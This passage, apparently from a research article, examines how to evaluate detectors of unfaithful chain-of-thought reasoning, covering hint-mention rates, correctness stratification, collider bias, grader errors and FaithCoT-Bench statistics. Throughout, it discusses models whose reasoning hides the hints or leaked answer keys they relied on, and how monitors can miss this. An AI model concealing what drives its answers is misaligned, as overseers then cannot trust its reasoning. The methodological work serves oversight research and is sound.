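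When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was positive for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer in the prompt's metadata, which the researchers think encourages post-hoc reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning the new reasoning by itself made the hinted answer less likely.

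A positive indirect effect shows that the new text can move the answer, but a rationalisation can do that too. An argument that concludes "so the answer is B" will usually make B more likely, even if the model's answer was already B before it wrote the argument. The measure does not show whether the argument was necessary for the answer while the hint was present.

The paper also reports how often at least one of several sampled chains mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this figure was close to 90% with 16 samples. The researchers take this as a sign that the chains that omitted the hint were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its runs would reach 89% with 16 samples, and an overseer normally reads just one. They reply that chance alone should raise the figure similarly for every type of hint, whereas it barely rose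 with more samples for hints in metadata or visual marks. Very low mention rates would also produce this result, since a hint mentioned in 0.1% of runs would reach only 1.6% with 16 samples.

The labels also had a problem. The judge used to detect mentions of the hint agreed with human annotators 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The main findings still held when the researchers kept only chains that contained no words from the hint.

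The objection applies to test sets built from hint-induced flips. If a hint reminds a model of the right method and the model then solves the problem by that method, the test set labels the chain unfaithful. A detector that checks whether the steps produced the answer would label it faithful, and this would count as an error. A low AUROC on flips could therefore mean that the detector is poor, or that it measures something other than whether the model disclosed the hint.

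## When does controlling for correctness mislead?

Stratifying by correctness, matching on it, and testing only on correct answers all hold correctness fixed. This removes bias if wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning are correlated because they share a cause. But if unfaithful reasoning affects whether the answer is correct, holding correctness fixed can hide a real signal or make a useless detector look good.

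*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses causal diagrams, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, to distinguish good controls from bad ones. Holding a good control fixed brings an estimate of one variable's effect on another closer to the truth, while holding a bad control fixed moves it further away. Here, the analyst wants to estimate the effect of unfaithful reasoning on a detector's score, and the possible control is correctness.

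| Role of correctness | Diagram | What holding correctness fixed does |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a cause with unfaithfulness | unfaithfulness ← difficulty → correctness → score | Removes a misleading association |
| Results from unfaithfulness | unfaithfulness → correctness → score | Removes part of the effect of unfaithfulness |
| Results from unfaithfulness and ability | unfaithfulness → correctness ← ability → score | Creates a misleading association |

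The diagrams show only the path that involves correctness. For a detector that can judge the reasoning itself, the diagram would also need an arrow directly from unfaithfulness to the detector's score.

Benchmark counts can't show which diagram applies, because all three are compatible with the same association between wrong answers and unfaithful labels. More than one may apply at once. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that choosing controls always requires knowing how the data arose.

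### When difficulty causes both

If hard questions lead to both rationalisation and errors, a detector can score well by reacting to the errors. Correctness is then a good control, even though difficulty is the common cause, because holding correctness fixed blocks the path from difficulty through errors to the detector's score.

Controlling for correctness only partly removes the effect of question difficulty if the detector also responds to difficulty in other ways. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard questions, getting 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. Its reasoning is unfaithful on 20% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, whether or not the answer is right. A detector that flags every hard question has a pooled AUROC of 0.71. Its AUROC is still 0.66 among correct answers and 0.63 among wrong ones, which gives a covariate-adjusted AUROC of 0.64.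 Two-thirds of the detector's advantage over chance remains after the adjustment, although it has not assessed any reasoning.

### When unfaithfulness causes the error

A misleading hint may make a model that was heading for the right answer switch to a wrong one. Suppose 80 of 100 chains that follow such hints without mentioning them end in wrong answers, as do 20 of 100 faithful chains. A detector that only recognises wrong answers then has a pooled AUROC of 0.80, but an AUROC of 0.5 among correct answers and among wrong answers.

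Which figure is right depends on the question. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not always towards the null* that an adjustment is excessive only relative to what the analyst wants to estimate. The pooled 0.80 measures how well the detector finds unfaithful chains in this mixture, where unfaithfulness really does cause errors, while the 0.5 measures how well it judges the reasoning by signs other than a wrong answer. The pooled figure also depends on how often the hints are right. If they were usually right and only 5 of the 100 unfaithful chains ended in wrong answers, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.43.

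Adjusting for an intermediate step can strengthen an effect, although researchers often assume that it only weakens one. In a simulation by Smit and colleagues, women with more education have a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher than other women, and the difference rises to 13 points after adjustment for smoking. More education leads to less smoking in the simulation, which offsets most of the other effects of education, and adjustment removes this offset. Similarly, a detector whose scores fall when the answer is wrong can look better after stratification by correctness than it would in use.

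### A false signal among correct answers

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* also covers variables with two causes, which statisticians call colliders. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear and throat infections are unrelated in the general population, a patient at the clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection than one who does, because they must have some other reason for being there.

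Ability and hidden shortcuts can be related in the same way among correct answers. In a hypothetical set of 400 cases, the model can solve the question in half. Independently of this, it uses a hidden shortcut, such as an unmentioned hint towards the correct option, in half of the cases. The answer is correct if the model can solve the question or uses the shortcut, and the reasoning is unfaithful if it uses the shortcut. The detector scores 1 if the model cannot solve the question and 0 if it can, regardless of whether it used the shortcut.

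| Able to solve it | Used a shortcut | Chains | Answer | Label | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | Correct | Unfaithful | 0 |
| Yes | No | 100 | Correct | Faithful | 0 |
| No | Yes | 100 | Correct | Unfaithful | 1 |
| No | No | 100 | Wrong | Faithful | 1 |

In the pooled data, half of the unfaithful chains and half of the faithful ones score 1, so the AUROC is 0.5. Among correct answers, half of the unfaithful chains still score 1, but every faithful chain scores 0, because a model with neither ability nor a shortcut would have got the question wrong. Half of the pairs are therefore wins and the other half ties:

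AUROC = 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75

The detector cannot detect shortcuts, but restricting the evaluation to correct answers makes it look fairly good. The covariate-adjusted AUROC is also 0.75, because all the unfaithful chains have correct answers. A matched sample would give the same result.

The effect is smaller but still substantial if correctness also depends on luck. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time when it has ability, a shortcut or both, and 25% of the time when it has neither and must guess. The detector's pooled AUROC is still 0.5, but its AUROC is 0.64 among correct answers and 0.31 among wrong ones, so it seems to work on correct answers and fail on wrong ones.

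The reversed step-removal score may be a detector of this kind if, as Angdembay and colleagues suggest, a model that can solve a problem recovers easily from losing a step. The score did better among correct answers than among wrong ones, which is consistent with this bias. Correctness cannot explain the score's success among correct answers alone, but ability could. The benchmark doesn't measure ability separately, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

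Test sets that contain only correct answers carry the same risk, even without statistical adjustment. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in health studies, where the way people enter or leave a study can distort associations as much as deliberate adjustment can. In the hint-induced flips, ability and the label are linked by design, since the faithful chains come from problems the model solved unaided.

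Colliders can also make a detector look worse. Suppose hard questions lead to unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, while careless slips lead to wrong answers and raise an LLM judge's score. Among wrong answers, a chain without a slip probably comes from a hard question, so it is more likely to be unfaithful. If half of the questions are hard, half of the chains independently contain a slip, and either one makes the answer wrong, a judge that reacts only to slips has an AUROC of 0.25 among wrong answers. A judge that can detect unfaithful reasoning but also reacts to slips would look weaker among wrong answers than it is.

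An evaluator can reduce both biases by measuring the missing variable, the model's ability to answer each question. The evaluator can estimate this ability by asking the model each question many times without a hint, and then compare only chains from questions with similar success rates. In the 400-chain example, all the correct answers to questions the model could solve get the same score, so the AUROC among them is 0.5.

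### What still varies within a group

Two wrong answers can differ in question difficulty, subject, length and the model that wrote them. Any of these can still separate faithful from unfaithful chains after stratifying by correctness, as the earlier results for length and for individual models showed. Stratifying by these factors too soon leaves too few examples. In FaithCoT-Bench, splitting the 107 unfaithful chains with correct answers by model and subject leaves an average of fewer than seven per combination. Angdembay and colleagues left combinations with fewer than ten chains or only one class out of their plots of individual combinations.

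Adjusting for length also requires a causal argument. If hard questions produce both longer chains and more rationalisation, the adjustment removes a bias. But if rationalising an answer takes more words, length is a consequence of unfaithfulness, and adjusting for it removes part of what the detector correctly found.

Controlling for correctness with an answer key also doesn't remove any effect of an LLM judge's own assessment of the answer. The judge may detect the error in only one of two wrong answers, perhaps because it can do the algebra in one chain but lacks the biology to check the other. If it gives higher scores to answers it judges wrong, its scores will vary within the group of wrong answers for reasons unrelated to the model's use of its reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that stratification cannot fully isolate this influence.

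The chain may also change the judge's verdict on the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* notes that reasoning can help a judge assess an answer when the two are equally sound, but that their quality may differ, especially when a correct answer follows flawed reasoning. An evaluator could ask the judge in a separate prompt whether each answer is correct, then compare only chains that have the same verdict from both the judge and the answer key.

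### Is it useful to flag wrong answers anyway?

An overseer wants to know about wrong answers as well as unfaithful reasoning, so one could object that stratifying by correctness discards useful information. *Paradoxical Collider Effect in the Analysis of Non-Communicable Disease Epidemiological Data* (2018) makes a related point: a predictive model may use a collider to improve its accuracy, but an estimate of a causal effect usually should not.

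The objection has some merit. In the May 2026 release, 621 chains have a wrong answer, unfaithful reasoning or both. Flagging every wrong answer would find 514 of them, or 83%. A detector that came close to this would be valuable to someone deciding which outputs to recheck.

But such a detector adds nothing if the overseer already has an equally good estimate of whether the answer is right, for example from the model's confidence or a program that checks solutions. If the detector predicts correctness better than that estimate, its developers should compare it with other error detectors. To measure what it adds about faithfulness, they can control for the overseer's estimate in the regression instead of the answer key.

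Flagging wrong answers also misses all 107 chains with a correct answer and unfaithful reasoning, which an accuracy check cannot find either. A model that copies from a leaked answer key will keep answering correctly until the key is missing or contains an error, so an overseer cannot detect the problem from its accuracy before then.

False alarms also matter. Most wrong answers in the release have faithful reasoning, so most of the flags would be wrong if read as judgments of faithfulness. The text of these chains probably contains the mistake that produced the answer, but an overseer who believes the flag may stop looking for it there. Angdembay and colleagues warn that screening with easily computed signals would direct scrutiny mostly towards wrong answers, where those signals did not measurably beat chance.

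### When there is no clean answer key

Many tasks have no list of correct options to compare with the model's answer. A language model can grade open-ended answers, but its mistakes put some of them in the wrong group. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a language model's grades agreed with human ones for 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The disagreements were lopsided:

| | Human grade: correct | Human grade: incorrect |
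|---|---|---|
| Model grade: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Model grade: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grading model often marked accurate answers incorrect because they were not specific enough. Human graders judged only 1.4% of the answers it marked correct to be wrong, but 28% of those it marked incorrect to be right. Stratifying by the model's grades would therefore leave correctness almost constant among the answers marked correct and quite mixed among those marked incorrect.

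Suppose that the rates of unfaithful reasoning behind right and wrong answers match those in the FaithCoT-Bench release, and that the grader's mistakes are otherwise unrelated to unfaithfulness. A detector that recognised only whether an answer was truly wrong would then have an AUROC of 0.64 in the group marked incorrect, compared with 0.5 if every grade were correct. The risk is greater if the same language model grades the answers and judges the reasoning, because a mistaken belief about the law could affect both. Grading can also be less reliable than in this example. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which used the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, a language model's grades differed substantially from those of human examiners.

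Partial credit causes a similar problem. If a proof can earn from 0 to 10 marks and the evaluator counts 5 or more as correct, proofs with 0 and 4 marks fall into the same group, and a detector that tracks marks can still tell them apart. Comparing only proofs with nearly equal marks would help, much as the prostate-cancer study matched men to within a year of age. But examiners often award marks for the steps as well as the result. Matching on these marks could remove signs of unfaithfulness that a detector should use, such as a skipped step.

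Two chains that give the same answer to the same question are either both right or both wrong, so they can be paired without an answer key. If they also come from the same model, its general ability to solve the question is the same for both, so the false signal in the 400-chain example cannot arise. This method works best for short answers. Two pieces of legal advice, for example, are rarely identical, so someone has to decide whether they give the same answer.
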